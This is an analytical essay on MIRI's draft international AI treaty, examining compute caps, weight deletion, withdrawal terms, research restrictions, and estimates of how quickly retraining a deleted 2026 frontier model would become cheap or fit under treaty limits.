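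The thresholds have stayed the same across versions, from *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the earlier version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May. The main change came in the November draft. The website's version would create a new international agency with a 15-member council, which could approve a short-notice inspection of a suspected site by majority vote. The November draft gives control to the United States and China and requires consensus on the Executive Council for such an inspection. As written, this would let either country block an inspection of its own territory, and the other would have to rely on its own intelligence agencies.

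### Existing models and withdrawal

None of the draft's fifteen articles requires a state to delete any weights. Scher and colleagues want people to keep the benefits of current AI, and they consider it impossible to stop the use of models whose weights are already public. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10^24 FLOP each. Under the draft, people could keep using all of them but could not improve them through large amounts of further training.

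This leaves the existing models available as teachers for distillation. DeepSeek trained a student model with 32 billion weights on about 4 billion tokens of R1's answers. One pass over that data takes about

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 8 × 10^20 FLOP,

which is less than a tenth of the amount that triggers monitoring. A permitted cluster of 16 H100s could do it in about a day. If a treaty required states to delete some models but left others of similar ability in use, a state could legally recover part of what it had given up.

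Scher and colleagues could accept existing models because, as of August 2025, those models did not seem able to bring superintelligence much closer. That assumption is now doubtful. In June 2026, Scher wrote in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that AI systems will probably do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. The November draft acknowledges that if such models exist, governments will have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Deletion would then be an obvious alternative to permanent monitoring.

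*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why MIRI doesn't count on deletion. Barnett, who also worked on the draft agreement, calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". Even if tamper-proof logs recorded every copy made during training, a developer might secretly extract the weights from its own secure hardware, which would be much easier for it than for an outsider. Barnett concludes that governments should stop dangerous models from being trained. This is good advice for models that don't exist yet, but it doesn't help a government that thinks a dangerous model is already running.

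Article XV of the draft covers withdrawal. A state may leave if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it has to help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI systems. In particular, it must hand over or permanently disable its monitored chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The article's only specific examples are hardware. It doesn't mention weights, though the requirement that the state be unable to deploy "systems above the Agreement thresholds" might cover them.

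A state could give up all its large clusters and still leave the agreement with its model weights intact. According to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. That state could run some copies on small clusters, though it could not serve millions of users.

A government that planned to break out would be more likely to keep its chips too. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger and point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear weapons programme despite sanctions. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo advised disarming states to take the steps that are hardest to reverse as early as possible. Article XV instead delays the destruction of hardware until a government has decided to withdraw and has little reason to cooperate.

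The commentary on Article XV lists stronger measures that the draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches that could permanently disable the chips in each other's clusters, require all new chips to stop working unless several states keep renewing their licences, or move important data centers to third countries. Any of these would make an earlier deletion more effective, because if a state left the agreement, the other parties could cut off its access to the chips needed for retraining without its cooperation.

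The draft also discusses decommissioning all AI chips and the factories that make them. A state might then take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for a breakout. Scher and colleagues decided against this because it would end the use of current AI, and they think inspectors can monitor the chips well enough.

### Why the monitored clusters would have to shrink

The limit of 16 H100s works only as long as a small cluster can't train a dangerous model in a reasonable time. A cluster of n chips, each performing r useful operations a second, performs n·r·T operations in a time T. To keep a capability that takes F operations out of reach for that long, the treaty needs a limit of

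n < F / (r·T).

If better methods reduce F by a factor a each year, the limit has to fall by the same factor. After t years it is

n(t) = 16 / a^t.

Scher and colleagues assume, based on the work of Ho and colleagues, that the compute needed to train a model to a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. They conclude that at this rate ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and monitoring data centers would no longer be enough. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

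MIRI doesn't give a date, but the formula can be used to make a rough estimate. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PCs. The table shows how the limit would fall at different rates of software progress.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Limit after one year | Limit after two years | Time until the limit reaches a home computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 H100s | 4 H100s | 5.6 to 7.3 years |
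| 3-fold | 5.3 H100s | 1.8 H100s | 3.5 to 4.6 years |
| 10-fold | 1.6 H100s | 0.16 H100s | 1.7 to 2.2 years |
| 60-fold | 0.27 H100s | 0.004 H100s | about 1 year |

Verification without research limits would work for about four years at MIRI's own rate. Barnett cites estimates of that rate from 3-fold to 60-fold a year and thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold back AI for more than "a few months". The table somewhat overstates the problem in the early years, because Scher and colleagues set the cap below the level at which they expect danger, though that margin would also shrink.

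As chips improved, 16 H100s' worth of computing would get cheaper and use less power, and many more people would own that much. The draft therefore restricts research on chips as well as on training methods. The limit itself wouldn't have to fall, because it is defined by computing speed.

Lowering the limit would not be easy, because smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think detection may become quite difficult below 100. They already consider the limit of 16 a challenge, though they mention 8 as a possible later limit. If the computing power needed for retraining falls threefold each year, going from 16 to 8 would offset less than eight months of progress.

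Each reduction would also need political approval. The head of the technical body could change the limit in an emergency, but only for 30 days, after which the United States or China could veto the change. The owners of the smallpox stocks were able to reopen the question at every deadline, and a limit that had to fall every year would give governments the same opportunity.

The draft would allow the technical body to test models trained under the agreement and measure how much ability developers were getting from a given amount of compute. After a deletion, the same tests would give early warning that its effect was wearing off.

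Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden drops in the computing needed to train a model than about a steady decline, which would be predictable. The introduction of the transformer, for example, cut the computing needed 7.2-fold by one estimate. They also worry that researchers might find a different approach to AI that needs far less computing.

### Can governments enforce limits on research?

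To stop the limit from shrinking, Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also covers ways to spread training across many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work to monitor and which to ban. States could not fund, teach or publish banned research, but work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

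MIRI argues that enforcement is feasible because few people can do this work. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors to six major models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Governments could interview the most important researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. They could also offer researchers other jobs, as the International Science and Technology Center did for former Soviet weapons scientists.

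Scher catalogs 28 possible measures and considers whistleblowers and intelligence work the most promising against secret projects. Whistleblowers could receive money as well as protection. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010.

Another measure would make the results of secret research much less useful, though it would not stop the research. Researchers could test a new training method on a few hidden chips, but they would want a large cluster to train a powerful model with it. If all the large clusters were monitored, inspectors could review the code and reject any method that wasn't on the approved list. The measure would fail if the state also had a large secret cluster.

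The most serious practical objection to the draft comes from MIRI's own research. Scher cites a study by Barnett, which found that developers had made about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The draft would leave a cluster of that size unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters. Scher replies that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so researchers who wanted to be sure an idea worked at scale would need more chips and would be easier to catch.

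Secret government programmes are harder still. States that refuse to let inspectors into military data centers would probably refuse access to classified research too. Barnett points out that this is a problem even if no secret programme exists, because a state can't easily prove that it has none. Since there are few experts, rivals might notice if several of them disappeared into government service. But once AI systems can do the research, a secret programme needs only chips and a capable model. Deleting models that can do this research would therefore make the research limits easier to enforce, as long as nobody kept a copy.

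Other objections concern scientific freedom. Scher and colleagues themselves call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". Scher warns that governments could use the measures for political repression, and that well-meaning officials could suppress legitimate work by mistake. Such mistakes are a considerable risk because the effects of research are hard to predict. For example, someone trying to make a medical model cheaper to train might find a method that also works for general-purpose models.

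The legal position in the United States is also uncertain. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the US "born secret" rule, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it. But the rule may conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided the question.

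Better data would be particularly hard to control, because paying experts to write examples or deleting poor web pages does not look much like dangerous research. Anson Ho credits better data with much of the recent fall in the compute needed for training. Scher suggests limits on AI-generated text or on the subjects that training data may cover, but concedes that inspectors might struggle to detect improvements.

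A ban on research could keep a deletion effective for several more years even if some people broke it. Scher's informal guess is that criminal penalties would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If 10% of the work continued and progress slowed in proportion, a threefold yearly fall in compute would become a fall of about 10% a year, since 3^0.1 ≈ 1.12. The limit on unmonitored clusters would then halve in about six years instead of less than eight months. The six-year figure is probably too optimistic, because the people who continued might choose the most promising projects and use AI to do more of the work.

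### Does a cap on compute make research limits unnecessary?

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* challenges the threefold figure on which MIRI's argument rests. Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, starts from the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the largest improvements in training save more as compute grows. They estimate that between 2017 and 2025 training became about 21,400 times more efficient at the scales developers actually used, but only 155 times more efficient for runs fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency doubled about every 13 months at that fixed scale, compared with every seven months at the scales developers used, and most of the fixed-scale gain came from the switch to the transformer.

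Forethought concludes that research limits are less necessary than MIRI thinks if a treaty sets a firm cap on the size of training runs, because much of the past progress depended on ever larger runs. It also concludes that research limits are less effective if training runs keep growing, because the advantage of a scale-dependent method becomes harder for researchers to miss as compute grows. If nobody had yet invented the transformer, even a badly built one would now be perhaps 100 times more efficient than the older design. This is a problem for *AI 2040*, a plan that would let training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while slowing progress in algorithms.

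Forethought is probably right that limits on research can't do much unless compute is limited too. MIRI's draft limits both, so the question is whether its cap could work without the research ban. A doubling every 13 months is about 1.9-fold a year, close to the 2-fold row in the table above. At that rate, limits on clusters would last six to eight years before they reached home computers. They could last much longer if no future invention is as important as the transformer.

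But Forethought's figures cover only pretraining. It suspects that reinforcement learning and other kinds of post-training also work better at large scale, but calls the question "deeply uncertain". It also cites a paper which found that filtering training data helps small runs but not very large ones. Under a cap, every legal run would be fairly small, so improvements like data filtering would keep their value. The estimates for recent models, which include some of these other gains, are mostly well above threefold a year.

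A treaty meant to last a few years could therefore start with limits on compute and postpone the most intrusive limits on research. A treaty meant to last for decades, as MIRI intends, would probably need both. In either case, the most valuable restrictions are those on methods that need little compute, because people could use such methods on clusters too small for inspectors to find.

### The slowdown proposals of autumn 2026

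In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower progress. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that leading labs "must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026). Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman expressed support. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that the industry's proposals depend on cooperation between companies and, to some extent, on government regulation.

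A slowdown defined by how fast capabilities improve is much weaker than MIRI's draft. A company could comply, keep all its existing weights, and make models of the same ability cheaper to train. It might even do more efficiency research, since researchers no longer working on stronger models could switch to it. To preserve the effect of a deletion, a slowdown agreement would need a separate rule about existing weights and something like Article VIII to limit efficiency gains.

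Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* that both governments had initially rejected the idea before their presidents were due to meet on 24 September. President Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American discussion "fear-mongering". Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused the American companies of trying to protect their market dominance.

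Jointly deleting the strongest models would partly address that accusation, because the leading country would give up the most. The United States would therefore be less likely to agree to it than to a slowdown that preserved its lead.

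## How quickly the deletion of a 2026 frontier model would lose its force

Suppose several states deleted their best models at the end of 2026, and one of these models had taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The formula for retraining cost gives the date by which somebody could replace that model for a given sum. A similar formula gives the date by which the replacement would fit under a treaty's limits on compute. These dates range from under two years to several decades after the deletion, depending mostly on how fast training methods improve.

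### The size of the deleted model

Developers usually keep their training compute secret, and outsiders seem to have guessed too high. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that pushed the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). The figure includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied there that the largest models could still have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models. Nesov guesses 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0 and 1.5 × 10^27 for a larger model due to start training in January 2027.

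The example uses Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the training run takes 208 million chip-hours and costs about $420 million. The upper case, a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would cost about $1 billion at $3 an hour. Both models are illustrative, and neither price is an estimate of what a developer paid.

### When retraining would cost $1 million

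At a cost of $1 million, small companies, university groups and some criminals could pay for the computing. If the cost starts at C0 and falls at a constant rate, it reaches a target C1 after

ln(C0 / C1) / ln(a·h) years,

where a is the yearly factor for software progress and h the yearly factor for cheaper compute. The rates in the table come from the GPT-2 record and the studies of frontier models, except for the 1.1-fold rate, which assumes a research ban that lets a tenth of the work continue.

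| Software progress | Compute price | Halving time | From $420 million | From $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold a year | Flat | 7.3 years | 63 years | 72 years |
| 2.23-fold a year | Flat | 10 months | 7.5 years | 8.6 years |
| GPT-2's record, 2.7-fold a year in total | Included | 8 months | 6.1 years | 7.0 years |
| 3-fold a year | Falls 1.4-fold a year | 6 months | 4.2 years | 4.8 years |
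| 10-fold a year | Falls 1.4-fold a year | 3 months | 2.3 years | 2.6 years |

The deletion would lose much of its force well before these dates. At the fastest rate, retraining the $420 million model would cost $30 million after one year and $2.1 million after two. With threefold software progress, it would cost $100 million after one year and $24 million after two. The starting price matters much less than the rate at which the cost falls. Raising the price from $420 million to $1 billion would delay these dates by only four months at the fastest rate, and by about a year if the cost fell 2.23-fold a year.

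The first row applies only if chips are limited as well as research. If the research ban worked but compute kept getting 1.4 times cheaper each year, the cost would reach $1 million after 14 years instead of 63. If chip prices stayed flat but research kept cutting the cost threefold a year, it would take 5.5 years. With both limits, the cost would halve about every seven years, which is not far from the 11 years for the energy used in uranium enrichment.

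Even then, the wait could be much shorter than 63 years. That figure assumes that unrestricted research would have cut the cost threefold a year. If the true factor is ten, the tenth of the work that continues under the ban still cuts the cost 1.26-fold a year, and the cost reaches $1 million after 26 years. A single discovery as large as the transformer, which brought a 7.2-fold saving by one estimate, would also take about 21 years off the 63.

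### When the run would fit under a treaty's limits

A cap on compute works differently from a price, because cheaper chips don't help a state get under it. A model that needs F operations at the time of deletion fits under a limit of L operations after

ln(F / L) / ln a years.

MIRI's draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Running at 40% of their maximum speed for a year, 16 H100s perform

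16 × (990 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (3.16 × 10^7) ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

The table shows how long it would be before each model fits under the cap and before 16 H100s could train it in a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | 10^24 cap, model of 3 × 10^26 | 10^24 cap, model of 5 × 10^26 | 16 H100s, model of 3 × 10^26 | 16 H100s, model of 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 60 years | 65 years | 77 years | 82 years |
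| 2-fold | 8.2 years | 9.0 years | 10.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3-fold | 5.2 years | 5.7 years | 6.7 years | 7.1 years |
| 10-fold | 2.5 years | 2.7 years | 3.2 years | 3.4 years |
| 50-fold | 1.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

A developer retraining a model under the cap would still need approval from inspectors for a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and they could refuse to let it rebuild a deleted model. The cap would therefore keep some of its value after the dates in the table, as long as inspectors can see the run. Nobody would have to report a run below 10^22 FLOP. The compute needed to retrain the smaller model would fall to that level after 9.4 years if it fell threefold a year, and after 4.5 years if it fell tenfold.

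The dates for 16 H100s matter more for secret retraining. They mark when the run would first fit into a year, so a model started then would be ready a year later. The owner could finish slightly sooner by waiting for better methods. If methods improve by a factor *a* each year and can't be changed during the run, the owner finishes earliest by starting when the run would take 1/ln *a* years. At tenfold improvement a year, that is about five months. The owner would start about four months later than the table suggests and finish more than two months sooner, roughly four years after the deletion.

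A secret cluster could be larger than that, since Scher and colleagues think detection may become quite difficult below 100 chips. A hundred H100s can perform 1.25 × 10^24 operations in a year, slightly more than the cap allows in one run. A state willing to hide that many could start retraining the model at about the time the compute required falls below the cap.

backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because unmonitored clusters may become dangerous sooner than their designers assumed. The smaller starting size alone has a moderate effect. A model of 10^26 FLOP would reach every limit in the table a year earlier than one of 3 × 10^26 at threefold a year, and six months earlier at tenfold. The worse news is what the low figure suggests about the rate. If developers built the leading models of 2026 with much less compute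 than outsiders believed, their methods must have improved faster than outsiders believed.

McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He thinks a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss some capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June. If the compute needed to replace the example's model falls tenfold a year, it would drop below 10^26 FLOP after six months and below 10^25 after 18. It may already be close to 10^26, because Nesov estimates that methods that became available in 2026, after Fable 5.0's pretraining, cut the compute needed for a model of the same ability about threefold, to about that level.

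### If progress slows as the model ages

The later dates are probably too early because they assume constant rates of decline. Roodman and Bye found that the price of using a given level of AI performance falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. On a logarithmic scale, the second rate is a little over a third of the first. If the compute needed for training follows the same pattern, a tenfold yearly fall would slow to about 2.3-fold after two years.

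When a varies with time, the compute needed after t years is

F(t) = F(0) · exp(−∫ ln a(s) ds), integrated from 0 to t.

The table compares three assumptions for the model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, with compute prices falling 1.4-fold a year. In the second row, ln a declines linearly for two years and then stays constant. In the third, it shrinks by the same proportion every year.

| Software progress | Retraining costs $1 million | Under 10^24 FLOP | A year on 16 H100s | Under 10^22 FLOP |
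|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold a year throughout | 2.3 years | 2.5 years | 3.2 years | 4.5 years |
| Slows to 2.3-fold, then steady | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 7.0 years | 10.6 years |
| Keeps slowing | 5.4 years | Never | Never | Never |

All three rows begin at the same rate of tenfold a year, so the first few months of data after a deletion would hardly distinguish them. In the second row, the compute needed falls 23-fold in two years, compared with 100-fold at a constant rate. In the third, the total reduction never exceeds about 90-fold, so retraining the model would always take more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

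The third row overstates how long deletion would keep its force. Programmers were still cutting GPT-2's training time in 2026, seven years after its release, and somebody may invent a new method that changes the trend. The second row is the most plausible, though its slowdown is based on the price of running models, which also reflects competition and profit margins. It suggests that a treaty like MIRI's, without limits on research, could keep the training needed to recreate the deleted model above the cap for about five years.

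### A state that keeps its data centers

A government that still has a large cluster can ignore most of these dates. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, or other chips of equal speed, would repeat the 3 × 10^26 FLOP run in 87 days. That size is realistic, since Broadcom alone shipped chips equivalent to two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The 87 days is also close to the length of the largest training runs, which outsiders usually put at three to four months, according to gw.

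Such a state could easily afford the $420 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in that quarter, or about $420 million every four days. If the state also kept its data and training recipe, the only additional time it would need is for post-training and testing.

Deletion therefore delays such a state only briefly, even on the first day. The delay is a quarter of a year, well short of the minimum of one year's warning that US officials wanted of an Iranian bomb. It also shrinks as training methods improve. If they improve threefold a year, the same cluster needs 29 days after one year and 10 days after two. If they improve tenfold a year, it needs 9 days after one year, and preparation would then take longer than training.

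A three-month delay is still better than none, because a state that has to retrain must occupy a large, visible cluster for weeks. Inspectors at the site could alert other governments, which could respond before the model was ready. But most of that warning would come from the inspectors, and it would lose its value if the state expelled them and nobody was prepared to act.

The falling cost of retraining matters much more to states left with few chips under a treaty, and to smaller actors who never had many. If the cost falls tenfold a year, the cluster needed to retrain the model in 87 days shrinks to 10,000 chips after one year and 1,000 after two. If it falls threefold a year, the cluster shrinks to 11,000 chips after about two years and 1,000 after more than four.

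At first, few countries would have enough chips to retrain a deleted model. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. But new computing capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If a state's cluster grew that fast, its retraining time would fall 7.5-fold a year with threefold annual software progress, and 25-fold with tenfold progress. A treaty that deleted models but let clusters grow would therefore lose its effect on breakout time considerably faster than the tables above imply.

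Destroying or confiscating the declared clusters would deal with this only if the declarations were complete. In the October edition of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. That would buy some 96,000 H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each. If all the smuggled chips were H100s, someone who assembled them in one place could retrain the example's model in three months. The chips are probably scattered among many buyers, which makes them less useful for a single training run but harder to recover.

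### Costs missing from the formula

The tables price only the computing for a successful run. A developer that has lost its records must also repeat research and failed experiments. OpenAI's 2024 budget suggests that all research computing costs about ten times as much as the final runs. Multiplying the starting cost by m delays every date in the first table by

ln m / ln(a·h) years.

If retraining costs ten times as much, deletion stays effective for about ten months longer at the fastest rate of progress, 1.6 years longer if software improves threefold a year and compute gets cheaper, and 24 years longer under limits on both research and chips. Destroying the records as well as the weights is therefore most useful in a treaty that also slows progress. Without such limits, it adds about a year, and only if the researchers don't remember what worked.

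Some costs don't fall when algorithms improve. If staff and data cost K dollars whatever the date, the full cost is

K + C0 / (a·h)^t,

which never drops below K. Twenty researchers on $200,000 a year would already cost $4 million. So the dates in the first table are when the computing would cost $1 million, and a newcomer with only that much money would still be unable to build the model. AI agents that can do the researchers' work may bring K down too, although the newcomer would first need access to capable ones.

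Data can cost much more than staff. Epoch AI says that Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion. Developers also buy material for reinforcement learning, such as automatically graded practice tasks, and this material now accounts for a large share of what models can do.

OpenAI's models show how large that share can be. Faisal reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A state that could afford to repeat only o3's pretraining might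 get a model closer to GPT-4o.

Better post-training also helps the state, because it can make up for a weaker base model. Among the open-weight models that Ivanov compared, scores at a fixed pretraining loss rose by 6.9 points a year. If that held for frontier models, a state that waited two years could start from a base model about 14 points weaker and still match the deleted model. Estimates that cover only pretraining exclude this saving. The tenfold rate is meant to include it, which is one reason to prefer that rate to the threefold one for the first year or two.

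These omissions make the dates too early for a newcomer. They matter little to the original owner if it kept its data, records and staff. But such an owner may well have kept its data centers too, in which case the price of retraining hardly affects its decision.

### Research done by AI

The rates in the tables come from models released before 2026. Since then, AI systems have taken over part of the work of improving AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimate that the company's models are improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace. They are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attribute about 80% of it to AI assistance.

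If the pace of software progress also doubled, the yearly factor would be squared, so a threefold fall in the compute needed would become ninefold and a tenfold fall would become a hundredfold. Every date in the second table would come in half the time. At ninefold a year, the compute needed to retrain the 3 × 10^26 FLOP model would fall below the 10^24 FLOP cap after 2.6 years instead of 5.2.

It is too early to put a doubled rate into the tables. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the researchers analyzed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. And even if new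 models improve faster, the cost of retraining old ones may not fall equally fast.

The pace could rise further. Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck that would prevent this. OpenAI's chief scientist also thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether such research would keep accelerating if compute stayed fixed, as it might under a treaty. He divides the process into three steps: better models do more research work, more work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. METR's findings convinced him that the first step is much stronger than he had thought. He changed his mind only slightly about the second, because researchers also need compute for experiments. The twofold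 speedup came without a shortage of that compute, which rules out the most pessimistic views, but a shortage could still appear later.

That shortage would come sooner under a treaty that limits clusters. An AI system working secretly on 16 chips could produce many ideas but test them only at small scale, so it would mostly find improvements that work on small runs. Limits on compute would therefore probably slow AI-run research but not stop it.

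### Would anyone still want the old model?

By the time retraining gets cheap, the deleted model may be obsolete. Leading models are already overtaken quickly. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Fable 5.2 then reached 174 in November 2026. Ivanov cites a long-run trend of 16.6 points a year for the frontier. On that trend, the best models would be 38 points ahead of the deleted one after 2.3 years, the earliest date in the first table. That is a larger gap than the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3.

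Open-weight models could make retraining unnecessary before then. The best of them scored about 152 in spring 2026, and Ivanov estimates that the open-weight frontier gains 13.3 points a year. If the deleted model had scored 174, like Fable 5.2, anyone could download a free equivalent around the end of 2027, about a year after the deletion, even though retraining might still cost tens of millions of dollars.

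Obsolescence is a good reason not to worry about a state that wants the model for commercial or military competition, because a three-year-old model gives little advantage over rivals that have much better ones and could use them for defense. But it offers little reassurance about dangers that don't depend on who is ahead. A model that could help somebody make a pathogen in 2026 could still do so in 2029, unless governments had improved vaccines, detection and controls on DNA synthesis in the meantime.

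The objection also depends on frontier models continuing to improve. If a treaty froze the frontier, the deleted model would not become obsolete, so deletion would have to stay effective for as long as the freeze lasted, which is much harder than staying effective until a better model is built.

If a treaty left out a country that was a major developer, that country would be about eight points ahead of the deleted model within six months, on the 16.6-point trend. The members would be giving up a capability that their rival already had, so they would have a strong reason to leave long before retraining cost $1 million.
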